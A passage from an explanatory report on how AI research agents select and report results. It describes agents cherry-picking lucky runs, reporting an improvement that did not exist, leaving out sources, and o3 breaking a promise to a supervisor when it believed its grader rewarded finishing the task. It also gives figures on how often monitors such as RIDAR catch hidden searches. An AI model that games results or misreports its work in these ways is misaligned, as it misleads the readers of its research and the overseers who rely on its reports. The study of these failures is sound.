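| 1 (best) | 82.0% | 31.5% | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 1.0% | 8.0% | 20.5% |
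| 3 | 7.5% | 3.5% | 9.5% | 11.0% |
| 4 | 2.5% | 15.0% | 3.0% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 0.0% | 49.0% | 1.0% | 10.0% |

The AI Scientist never chose the run with the worst training and validation scores in one condition, but chose it about half the time in the other. Agent Laboratory's choices shifted in the same direction, but less. If the test data had not affected the selection, each system would have chosen the same runs in both conditions.

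The reversed sets are a little artificial, and a careful researcher might also avoid a model that does very well in training and very badly on test data, because something may be wrong with it. But that doesn't explain why The AI Scientist so often chose the run that did worst in training and best on test data, which should look at least as suspicious. The 200 choices also come from only 20 projects, so they are not fully independent, though a change from 0% to 49% is too large for this to matter much.

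The experiment shows which runs the systems prefer but doesn't measure how much this inflates their published results. If the candidates have similar test scores, picking the highest will inflate the result only slightly. The preference affects positive results as well as null ones, because a system that favours high scores will also pass over a modest improvement for a bigger one.

Luo and colleagues found less sign of selection in another experiment. They gave the systems two equally valid measures of accuracy and corrupted the test data so that one measure looked worse than the other. When one particular measure came first in the instructions, Agent Laboratory's choice was arbitrary but didn't depend on the result. It reported only that measure in all 20 runs, including the ten in which that measure looked worse.

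The AI Scientist's choice of datasets is harder to interpret. When it had access to the best existing score on each dataset, 47% of its choices came from the easiest fifth, compared with 18% when it didn't. Easy datasets produce high scores, but they also had the highest existing scores to beat, so choosing them did not clearly help the system.

Some papers also misdescribed their data. In another experiment, Luo and colleagues gave wrong labels to 20% or 30% of the test examples, so even a perfect method should have scored only about 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist reported accuracy between 97% and 100% in four of its 20 runs. It had replaced the data with small subsets or with data it had generated, and it didn't always disclose this in the final paper.

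A reviewer who sees only the paper would struggle to notice any of this. Luo and colleagues had another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, check a set of projects for selection by test score, which was present in half of them. Given only the papers, it caught 32% of the affected projects and wrongly flagged 25% of the others. Given the logs and code as well, it caught 67% and wrongly flagged 27%.

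### InnovationEval

The systems that Luo and colleagues tested had selection built in, but more recent agents have chosen the best of many runs on their own initiative. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI published InnovationEval, a test of whether AI can invent a new machine-learning technique. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarises the test. Epoch AI gave two agents, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 hours each of computing time on AI chips to find a training technique that would beat a strong baseline. It compared their gains with those of a technique that human researchers had recently published and that neither model had seen.

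Neither agent came close to matching the human technique. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the technique's gain, but this fell to 15% after accounting for how much the method slowed training. Fable 5's method brought no improvement, although Fable 5 reported one.

When they struggled to make progress, both agents repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would produce some better scores. Their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model). It mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and only for some of the measures, while Sol didn't mention them.

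Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, add that the agents submitted the best result for each dataset separately. An invented example shows why that makes a difference. Suppose a method is useless, the agent runs it ten times, and chance moves the score on each dataset up or down with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. On average, the best of ten such scores is about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. If there are four datasets and the scores vary independently, then

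- choosing one run by its average score gives an apparent gain of 1.54 × 1/√4 ≈ 0.8 points
- choosing the best run separately for each dataset gives an apparent gain of about 1.5 points.

Rerunning an experiment is good practice if the author reports the average, as The AI Scientist does with its repeats. The average of the same ten runs would have shown that the method had no effect.

Owen and Bye say it is unclear how far this was intentional cheating, real confusion or incoherent behaviour. Confusion doesn't seem to explain Fable 5's behaviour well, given what it wrote about why it did the reruns. But it did mention the reruns, though barely, and we wouldn't quite expect that from an agent determined to hide them.

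The agents also made their methods look more original than they were. They described in detail mechanisms that did little, and they barely acknowledged the earlier work they had drawn on. Owen and Bye note that the write-ups weren't directly untrue. The agents left out important information, as did the TESS researchers who omitted conditions and outcomes from their articles.

Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, also attempted the task. Both had probably seen the human technique in their training data, so the task was no longer a clean test of invention. Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding the human technique, but didn't mention its source. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the technique and gave up after several experiments gave negative results. It then presented another change as its main innovation, though that change contributed little to its score. These omissions also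 make the work look better, but they concern an idea's source or importance rather than lucky runs.

### Agents that gave up their positive claims

In August 2026, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues published *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, in which they gave agents the central questions of two unpublished conference papers and asked the original authors to grade the results. They call this method a shadow evaluation. They chose it partly because of a file-drawer problem among AI developers, who can submit many AI-written papers to ordinary peer review and announce only the ones that are accepted.

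The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model usage, and computing time for experiments. One question was whether researchers can break a language model's personality into separate traits and control them by adjusting the model's weights. The other was how to build an alarm for when TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data, becomes less accurate on new data.

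Kirgis and colleagues checked the agents' logs and code and found no significant case of p-hacking or cherry-picking, though seven of eleven collaborators had expected one or the other before the results were in. The agents started with more marketable claims and gave them up in favour of negative results.

Each agent had another copy of the model review its drafts and could also send them to outside AI reviewing tools. The order of events mostly suggests that these reviews did not drive the agents to null results. The TabPFN agent tried six approaches, rejected all of them within 14 hours and settled on a negative paper before it sent out a first draft. Ten rounds of AI review followed, each ending in a "weak reject". The agent working on personality traits had likewise dropped its planned headline claim after an early null result. It later received a harsh review (3 out of 10) and ran stronger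 experiments in response. A comparison with a rival method then overturned its new headline claim, so review probably did help to remove a positive result in that case.

The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, and the agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. A human author in this position might instead have searched the data for a significant result or dropped the project. One of the outside tools was more lenient and recommended accepting early drafts. Kirgis and colleagues say both agents gave its recommendations too much weight.

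This doesn't necessarily mean that the agents valued honesty over a good score. They had to produce a paper, and a negative result may have been the easiest kind of paper to finish. Some of Kirgis's collaborators argued that settling on a negative result so early was similar to gaming the task. Kirgis and colleagues disagree, because they define gaming as winning a high score with an attractive but unsupported result. Both agents stopped exploring while they still had plenty of time, and ended with more than half of their model budget unspent.

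### Why the null papers got low marks

The original authors graded both papers as conference reviewers would and rejected them.

| | Personality traits | TabPFN alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2 | 1 |

Neither reviewer marked a paper down simply for having a null result. Viet Nguyen gave the TabPFN paper 1 out of 6 but thought its null findings were correct, having found in earlier work that the signals the agent tested don't help. Nguyen also praised the paper's honesty, but called it "a huge leap" to conclude from a few failed signals that no signal inside the model could work. One of the AI reviews had made nearly the same criticism. Nguyen's other main complaint was that the alarm the paper recommended, which used only the model's predictions,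 closely copied existing methods.

David Africa, who gave the other paper 2 out of 6, even counted one of its null findings as a strength. The agent had trained a model on text with a misaligned tone, and the model picked up the tone but did not start giving seriously harmful answers. Africa found this significant because earlier research would have led people to expect worse behaviour. But Africa suspected that harmful behaviour failed to appear largely because the datasets were small and hand-made. If so, the null result shows little about whether such training is dangerous. Africa also criticised the hand-picked traits and the dense writing, and thought the main measure, which counted words typical of each trait, might be circular.

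Kirgis and colleagues describe the agents' negative results as underpowered, meaning the experiments had too little chance of detecting a real effect. This was a large part of the problem, but more data alone wouldn't have fixed either paper. Nguyen asked for tests on more real datasets but wrote that these wouldn't change the score, apparently adding that a new detection method might. Africa thought the paper would be much stronger if it showed a practical use for the approach.

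So the reviewers held the lack of a positive contribution against the papers, to some extent. That is easier to defend here than at a journal, because the agents' instructions asked for a working alarm and method of control. To isolate a penalty for null results, Kirgis and colleagues would have needed reviews of otherwise identical papers with successful results, as in the experiment on orthopaedic reviewers. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had spent months on their own answers to the same questions.

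### GPT-5.6 Sol in two settings

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that searched for good runs in InnovationEval. This time, Sol recorded its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative finding. One run in each setting is weak evidence, but it suggests that what an agent reports depends on the task as well as the model.

The cases differ in several ways at once:

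| | Models | Instructions | Judge | Scores the agent could see | What it reported or selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist at the workshop | o1 and others | Explore the limits of deep learning | Human reviewers at a workshop for negative results | Performance of each run | A null result, in the successful paper |
| Luo and colleagues' test | o3-mini and others | Build a model that classifies sequences | The system's own selection mechanism | Training, validation and test scores | Runs with high test scores |
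| InnovationEval | Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol | Beat a strong baseline | Epoch AI, mainly by measured improvement | Performance of each run | The best of many near-identical runs |
| Shadow evaluations | Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol | Answer an open question in a conference-quality paper | Authors of the original study | Experimental results and AI reviews | Null results with many caveats |

The most plausible explanation for Sol's change in behaviour is that it was trying to raise a different kind of score. In InnovationEval, success meant a measured improvement, and an agent could get closer to that by repeating the same run and keeping the luckiest result. A lucky run helps a paper much less if a reviewer objects to the choice of data or the logic of the argument. The agents in the shadow evaluations knew that the judges would use a conference review form, so they had reason to care about such objections.

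Instructions may also explain part of the difference. In the Opus 4.8 runs, Kirgis and colleagues told the main agent to double-check the work of the helper agents it set up. They found five cases in which a helper had invented or misrepresented results, and the main agent caught all of them before the final draft. Without that instruction, some of those results might have ended up in the papers and made the agents' reporting look less honest.

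### Reporting by newer agents

The broadest evidence on newer agents comes from *Into the Unknown*, a 2026 benchmark. Nine agents each wrote papers on 15 open problems, mostly in the physical sciences. A language model checked the papers against the agents' files, and 21 of 135 passed its integrity test.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that the papers often failed checks on whether the text matched the work, but almost never failed checks for outright cheating, such as writing a desired value directly into the code. They also traced 256 numbers by hand. About four in five of the unsupported ones existed in the agent's files but came from a different experiment, measure or run.

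The selective reporting in InnovationEval appears to resemble authors' self-selection, but only partly, because an agent can also pick up the wrong number by accident. If the agents were selecting, most of the errors should favour the papers' claims. The hand labels can't show whether they do, because they record only whether a number came from the right source.

The most recent agents did much better on the benchmark's checks of whether numbers could be traced:

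| Agent | Traceability checks failed |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 52.8% |
| Opus 5 | 58.3% |
| Fable 5 | 55.6% |
| Opus 5.5 | 13.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0% |

The size of the advantage depends on who or what checks the papers. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a different model grade 30 of the papers, it passed twice as many as the first model. Their automatic checker confirmed only 14% of the numbers in the Opus 5.5 papers it covered, compared with 76% for Astra. Human readers could trace most of the claims that the checker failed to confirm, so the rest of Opus 5.5's numbers aren't necessarily wrong.

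Sol's low failure rate also shows what this kind of check can miss. In InnovationEval, Sol's inflated scores came from real training runs, so checking where each number came from might not have caught them. To detect the selective reporting, a checker would also have to count the runs Sol left out.

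## Which stage matters when reviewers' scores are an agent's reward

Human authors learn what reviewers want from a few decisions on their own papers and from what colleagues tell them. An agent trained on reviewers' scores gets this feedback on every paper it writes, and the training changes the agent itself. CycleResearcher, for example, was trained to write papers more like the versions that simulated reviewers scored highest.

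The reviewers score only the finished paper, but if the agent also runs its own experiments, training can reinforce everything it did to produce that paper. Suppose one version of the paper scored best because the agent tried many analyses and kept the one that came out significant. Because the reviewers preferred the significant result, training makes the agent more likely to select its results this way again, even though no reviewer saw the search or would have approved of it.

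### A worked example

In this invented example, an agent studies an effect that doesn't exist, and each analysis it tries has a 5% chance of a false positive. Reviewers give 6 to a paper with a positive result and 5 to an otherwise identical paper with a null result.

If the agent reports its first analysis, its average score is 5 + 0.05 = 5.05. If it runs 20 independent analyses and reports the best, the chance of at least one false positive is

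1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

and its average score is 5.64. The share of its papers with a positive result rises from 5% to 64%, and all of those results are false.

An auditor using the stage ratios for human authors would miss this almost entirely. The agent writes up and submits every study, so the write-up and submission ratios are both 1. The auditor would find only a mild preference among reviewers, although that preference causes the excess of false positives.

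Weakening the reviewers' preference for significant results may not help much. An agent that has found nothing so far has a 5% chance of gaining a point from its next analysis, so that analysis is worth 0.05 points on average. If the agent loses less than this by running it, it should carry on until a result is significant, which takes 20 analyses on average. Cutting the preference to a tenth of a point lowers the value of an analysis to 0.005 points, but an agent that loses almost nothing by running one should still carry on.

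When scores are noisy, a weak preference for positive results slows training but doesn't change its direction. Suppose the scores of two versions also differ for other reasons, by a normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of 1 point. A one-point preference then puts the positive version ahead 84% of the time, and a 0.2-point preference puts it ahead 58% of the time.

### Removing the penalty or reporting every run

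The two obvious remedies are for reviewers to give null and positive papers the same score, or for the agent to be required to report every analysis. Full reporting works only if reviewers allow for the number of analyses. Chance alone would produce one significant result in 20, so a reviewer who still gives 6 to a paper that lists all 20 leaves the reward unchanged. If reviewers divide the 5% threshold by 20, the chance of a false positive falls back to 4.9%.

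The table shows the agent's average score under each rule. The last row adds an agent that picks a safe question, where the effect almost certainly exists and a single analysis has a 90% chance of detecting it.

| What the agent does | Reviewers prefer positive results | Reviewers give 5 to both | Every run reported and allowed for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports its first analysis | 5.05 | 5.00 | 5.05 |
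| Runs 20 and reports the best | 5.64 | 5.00 | 5.05 |
| Picks a safe question | 5.90 | 5.00 | 5.90 |

Either remedy removes the gain from searching, but full reporting still leaves the agent a strong reason to study what everyone already knows. A safe question earns the agent 0.85 points more than the question with no effect, while searching gains it 0.59, and the agent can earn the 0.85 points with honest papers.

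Equal scores remove that incentive too, but they don't correct habits the model already has. A language model learns what a paper looks like from published papers, most of which report positive results. If it has learned to search for significance, a reviewer who gives every paper a 5 won't discourage that.

### How an agent's position differs from a human author's

An extra attempt can cost very little. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that general-purpose agents produced 117 computer science papers for about $9 each. At that price, an agent could write 20 papers for $180 and submit the best one. The same study puts the cost of a rival system, FARS, at about $1,040 per paper. Running another analysis within a study can cost even less than writing another paper, since an agent may spend most of its time deciding what to do rather than computing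 the result.

An agent may also have less reason than a human to leave null results in the file drawer. A human who drops a null study can spend the time saved on another project, but an agent whose task ends with a paper may earn nothing if it doesn't submit one. In that case, even a null paper that reviewers score 5 would earn the agent more than no paper.

Whether the agent has a reason to withhold null results depends on how the developer combines the scores. Suppose an agent runs 100 studies of effects that don't exist, and five come out positive. Submitting all 100 papers earns 505 points, or 5.05 per paper. Submitting only the five positive ones earns 30 points, or 6 per paper. Rewarding the total therefore gives the agent a reason to submit everything, while rewarding the average score of submitted papers gives it a reason to withhold null results. If the agent may submit only one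 paper from every 20 studies, it can earn the same 5.64 as before by withholding the other 19.

An agent's logs show its developer which analyses it left out, but outsiders often can't see those logs. They can't tell from the code alone what the agent ran, though an execution trace would show them. In *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues examined 24 research systems and found that 83% released their code, but only 38% released the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run.

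### Whether training makes models follow their grader

The argument so far rests on incentives. It assumes that training makes a model respond to what its grader rewards, even when its developers want something else. Some direct evidence now supports this assumption.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that aimed to improve its capabilities and included no safety training. They trained the model further on invented documents, such as news articles and academic papers, that described its grader's preferences as established fact. They did this because a capable model that was simply told what its grader liked might disbelieve the claim or recognise it as a test.

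They made two copies of each version. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other learned the reverse. If each copy then leans towards what it learned the grader rewards, the model is following its grader rather than its developers.

In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then needed that tool to finish the task.

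| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version already broke its promise at about the higher rate before it was trained on the documents. So its dishonesty did not come from believing that the grader rewards finishing, but believing that the grader rewards honesty made it mostly keep its promise.

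Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend in coding style, where the choice has no moral weight. As training went on, the model sided more with the grader against users and developers on average across 14 coding tests, though the strength of the trend varied. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the work, describes the use of a fictional EU regulation as a control. When the conflict was between two parties other than the grader, the gap stayed small and changed little, so the model had not just become more obedient to everyone.

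None of these graders was reviewing research papers, and the tested versions of o3 were not the released model. The study supports one step in the argument, that this kind of training can make a model more sensitive to what it believes its grader rewards. It doesn't show that an agent trained on reviewers' scores will hide null results. A direct test would train two copies of a research agent, one with reviewers who prefer positive results and one with reviewers who don't, and compare which runs each copy leaves out.

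Some human authors withhold null results because they expect reviewers to mark them down. An agent that has read about publication bias might do the same, even if its reviewers don't penalise null results. It might also report everything only when it thinks somebody is checking the logs. Højmark and colleagues warn that training against bad behaviour may only update a model's beliefs about what is rewarded.

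### Letting reviewers see the logs

When reviewers see only the manuscript, their scores reward whatever is written in it. Zhang and colleagues compared two kinds of automated review on 117 papers written by three agents. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer scored the papers from the manuscripts alone. The three agents each reviewed all the papers too, and could also open the code, logs and result files. The researchers also inspected every paper themselves to check whether it matched its files.

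| Agent | Score from manuscript alone | Score with code and logs | Papers that did not match their files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 5.45 | 4.60 | 31% |
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 4.93 | 4.51 | 5% |
| Kimi Code (K2.5) | 4.24 | 3.38 | 77% |

When reviewers saw only the manuscript, Claude Code's papers scored about as well as the average human submission to ICLR. When they could also see the files, every agent's scores fell, and those of the agent with the fewest mismatches fell least.

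It isn't clear how much of the fall comes from seeing the files. The two kinds of review used different systems and instructions, so the second may just have been harsher. Scores for Claude Code's and Kimi Code's papers also fell by almost the same amount, although Kimi Code's papers failed to match their files more than twice as often. Having the same reviewer score each paper with and without its files would settle this.

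The manuscript-only reviewer was also poor at telling good papers from bad. It scored accepted ICLR papers only 0.25 points higher than rejected ones, while human reviewers scored them 1.52 points higher. This comparison favors the human reviewers, because their scores helped decide which papers were accepted. Even so, an agent trained on such a weak signal would mostly learn the reviewer's quirks.

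One of those quirks conflicts with the worked example. Zhang and colleagues observed that both kinds of automated review gave credit for honesty about negative results, which they say human reviewers would not count as a strength. They didn't quantify this or test matched papers that differed only in the result. Still, automated reviewers may not penalize null results the way human readers do, and could even reward them.

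Reversing the penalty, so that null papers score higher than positive ones, rewards an agent for running experiments too small to reliably detect real effects. Suppose reviewers give 6 to a null paper and 5 to a positive one, and the effect is real. A large study that detects the effect 80% of the time earns 5.20 on average, while a tiny one that detects it 10% of the time earns 5.90. Codex's papers fit this pattern to some extent. "Negative" and "pilot" were common words in its titles, and 41% of its papers were underpowered. But nothing suggests that Codex learned to write this way from reviewers' scores, and careful agents with little computing time might well write similar papers.

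### Checking for missing runs

Checking a paper's numbers against its files would not have exposed the selection in InnovationEval, so a reviewer also has to look for what the paper leaves out.

In *RIDAR*, Siow, Xin and colleagues (2026) built a system that counts 14 kinds of violation, including selective reporting, which they define as leaving completed unfavourable results out of the report or its conclusions. One language model reads an agent's log piece by piece and answers a fixed list of questions. These include whether unfavourable results, even those from unfinished runs, appear in the paper and in its conclusions, and whether the results of any design the agent replaced are missing. A second model checks each suspected violation against the log and looks for any that the first missed.

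Siow and colleagues had 17 AI researchers mark violations in 60 logs by hand. RIDAR found 83% of these, and 87% of its findings matched theirs. It also found at least one violation in 299 of another 300 logs. More than half of the findings concerned misdescribed work or overstated claims.

A version that monitors agents as they work and tells them about problems reduced the average number of violations left at the end from 14.9 to 9.4. This 36.8% reduction is only weak evidence about selective reporting, because false citations, misused citations and misdescribed work accounted for 198 of the 328 fewer violations. The monitor and the system that counted the remaining violations also shared a list of questions and one of their models, so they probably miss some of the same violations. Siow and colleagues examined eight cases where the monitored agent ended up with more violations than the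 unmonitored one, and found that the monitor had not detected 85% of those that remained.

Whether a check like this would deter an agent depends on what happens when it catches one. Return to the agent that runs 20 analyses, and suppose the check catches a hidden search 83% of the time. (That is RIDAR's rate for violations in general, and its rate for selective reporting may be different.) If reviewers treat the caught paper as a null result and give it 5, the agent's average is

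5 + 0.64 × 0.17 ≈ 5.11

which is still more than the 5.05 it would earn honestly. The check would have to catch about 92% of hidden searches to make them unprofitable. If a caught paper gets 4 instead, catching 46% is enough. But a harsher punishment also falls on honest agents when the check is wrong, and about one in eight of RIDAR's findings did not match anything the human experts had marked.

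### Replaying the agent on other data

Even a complete log may not show how strongly an agent's results influenced which analysis it reported. The agent might look at 30 results and report the analysis it would have chosen anyway, or it might choose purely by significance without saying so.

Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, avoid this problem by running the agent again. To show how large the problem is, they first simulated a trial of an employment programme that had no effect on any outcome and asked agents for a "compelling, defensible finding". In the same prompt, they told the agents to explain their choice and discuss how exploratory the finding was.

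| Model | Datasets with a significant result |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% |

An agent would get these rates by reporting the best of about 15 to 76 independent analyses, according to the formula in the worked example. So current agents search when a prompt encourages it, though this experiment doesn't show where they learned to.

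The correction starts with the analysis code that the agent wrote. Gunsilius and colleagues run this code on many random subsamples of the data and sort them into those where the analysis looks at least as significant as it originally did and those where it looks weaker. They then start fresh copies of the agent on subsamples of both kinds, with the original prompt, and count how often it picks the same analysis. The corrected p-value is

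reported p-value × (chance of picking the analysis when it looks this good) / (overall chance of picking it)

If the agent would pick the analysis whatever its p-value, the ratio is 1 and the p-value stays the same. Now suppose an agent always reports the smallest of 20 independent p-values, and has just reported 0.01. If there are no real effects, the chance that it picks a given analysis is about 91% when that analysis has a p-value of 0.01 or less, and 5% overall. The ratio of these chances is about 18, and multiplying 0.01 by it gives a corrected p-value of about 0.18.

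In the simulated trial, this cut GPT-6-Luna's false positive rate from 98% to 5.1%. With data from three real studies and a treatment that could have had no effect, the rate fell from 97% to 5.9%. Part of the reduction comes from analyses the method cannot assess because none of the replays chose them again. The method treats their results as not significant, which happened in 19 of the 99 simulated datasets.

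The correction also makes the test miss more true effects. When the programme raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, a test fixed in advance detected the effect 79% of the time, compared with 49.5% for the corrected test. If reviewers used the corrected p-value and still gave significant results a 6 and other results a 5, an agent that planned the right test in advance would average 5.79, while one that searched and had its result corrected would average 5.50. Agents would then have a good reason to commit to an analysis before seeing the data.

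Agents don't always select, though. Gunsilius and colleagues also gave them survey data from a well-known 1994 study of fast-food employment before and after New Jersey raised its minimum wage, and asked for the most statistically compelling result. GPT-6-Luna found a rise in employment with a p-value of 0.025, which the correction raised to 0.043. Claude Sonnet 5.5 looked at about 30 results but declined to lead with the most significant one, and its ratio was almost exactly 1.

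Replaying is better suited to checking an important claim than to use in a training run, because it takes many replays. The best simulated result used 640 per dataset, and the minimum-wage example used 3,000. The method also assumes that the agent describes its analysis truthfully, which is doubtful because the papers by Claude Code and Kimi Code often failed to match their files. It corrects only for choices made within one dataset, so it can't detect an agent that ran 20 studies and submitted one.

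### Disclosing how many attempts failed

Readers can detect selection between studies only if they know how many studies there were. In August 2026, OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which contains an unreleased model's solutions to ten long-standing problems. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) remarked that there was no news of how many problems the company had paid to attempt without success.

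In October OpenAI released 722 more papers, and this time it reported how many problems it had tried the model on. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), the number was about 4,000, and the company arranged its results in 372 groups, or roughly one for every 11 problems. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, adds that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, so the problem count probably doesn't omit many retries.

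In mathematics, the number of failed attempts helps readers judge the model rather than the theorems, because a correct proof is still correct if it was the only success in 4,000 attempts. But a significant result in a drug trial or a survey is weaker evidence if it was selected from many attempts. If an agent tested 4,000 effects that didn't exist, about 200 tests would come out significant at the usual 5% threshold, and a reader who saw only those 200 papers couldn't tell that they were all false. Experimental research therefore needs a count of failures more than mathematics does, and ideally a list of what each attempt tested and found.

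### How much AI might amplify an already biased literature

All these remedies concern new studies. An agent also reads old ones, and Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, argues that this makes publication bias worse. An AI system retrieves mostly positive papers, summarises them too confidently and then passes its ideas to automated reviewers who like positive claims. Chauhan gives each step a multiplier and concludes that a standard system amplifies the bias about 2.18 times:

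1.4 (retrieval) × 1.3 (writing) × 1.2 (review) ≈ 2.18

Chauhan calls these multipliers "first-order estimates, not direct measurements", and they come from studies of other things. The figure for retrieval rests partly on the first TESS audit, which found that researchers were more likely to write up and publish strong results. This selection happens before a paper enters the literature, so using it for retrieval risks counting the same bias twice. The figure for review is based on language models' preferences for longer answers and for whichever answer comes first, neither of which is a preference for positive results.

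Chauhan also tries lower multipliers, gets 1.52 and 1.33, and takes this as a sign that the conclusion is robust. But the definition requires every multiplier to be at least 1, so no choice of multipliers could show that AI reduces the bias. If automated reviewers give extra credit for honest negative results, as Zhang and colleagues observed, the multiplier for review could be below 1.

Applying 2.18 to Chauhan's own measure of bias raises a further problem. The measure is the share of published claims presented as successful minus the share that are true. For psychology, Chauhan puts these shares at 92% and 36%, a gap of 56 percentage points. If an AI system presented every one of those claims as successful, the gap would grow to 64 points, or 1.14 times its original size. It could grow further only if the system also favoured claims that were less likely to be true. Multiplying 0.56 by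 2.18 gives 1.22, but a difference between two shares cannot exceed 1. Chauhan says the result is an index rather than a probability, but that makes it unclear what quantity has doubled.

The proposed direction of the effect is still plausible, at least for retrieval and writing. Chauhan cites a study in which language models' summaries of scientific papers overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases. Researchers could measure the size of the effect by giving an agent a collection of papers with a known share of null results, then measuring that share again among the papers it retrieves, the findings it cites and the ideas that survive automated review.
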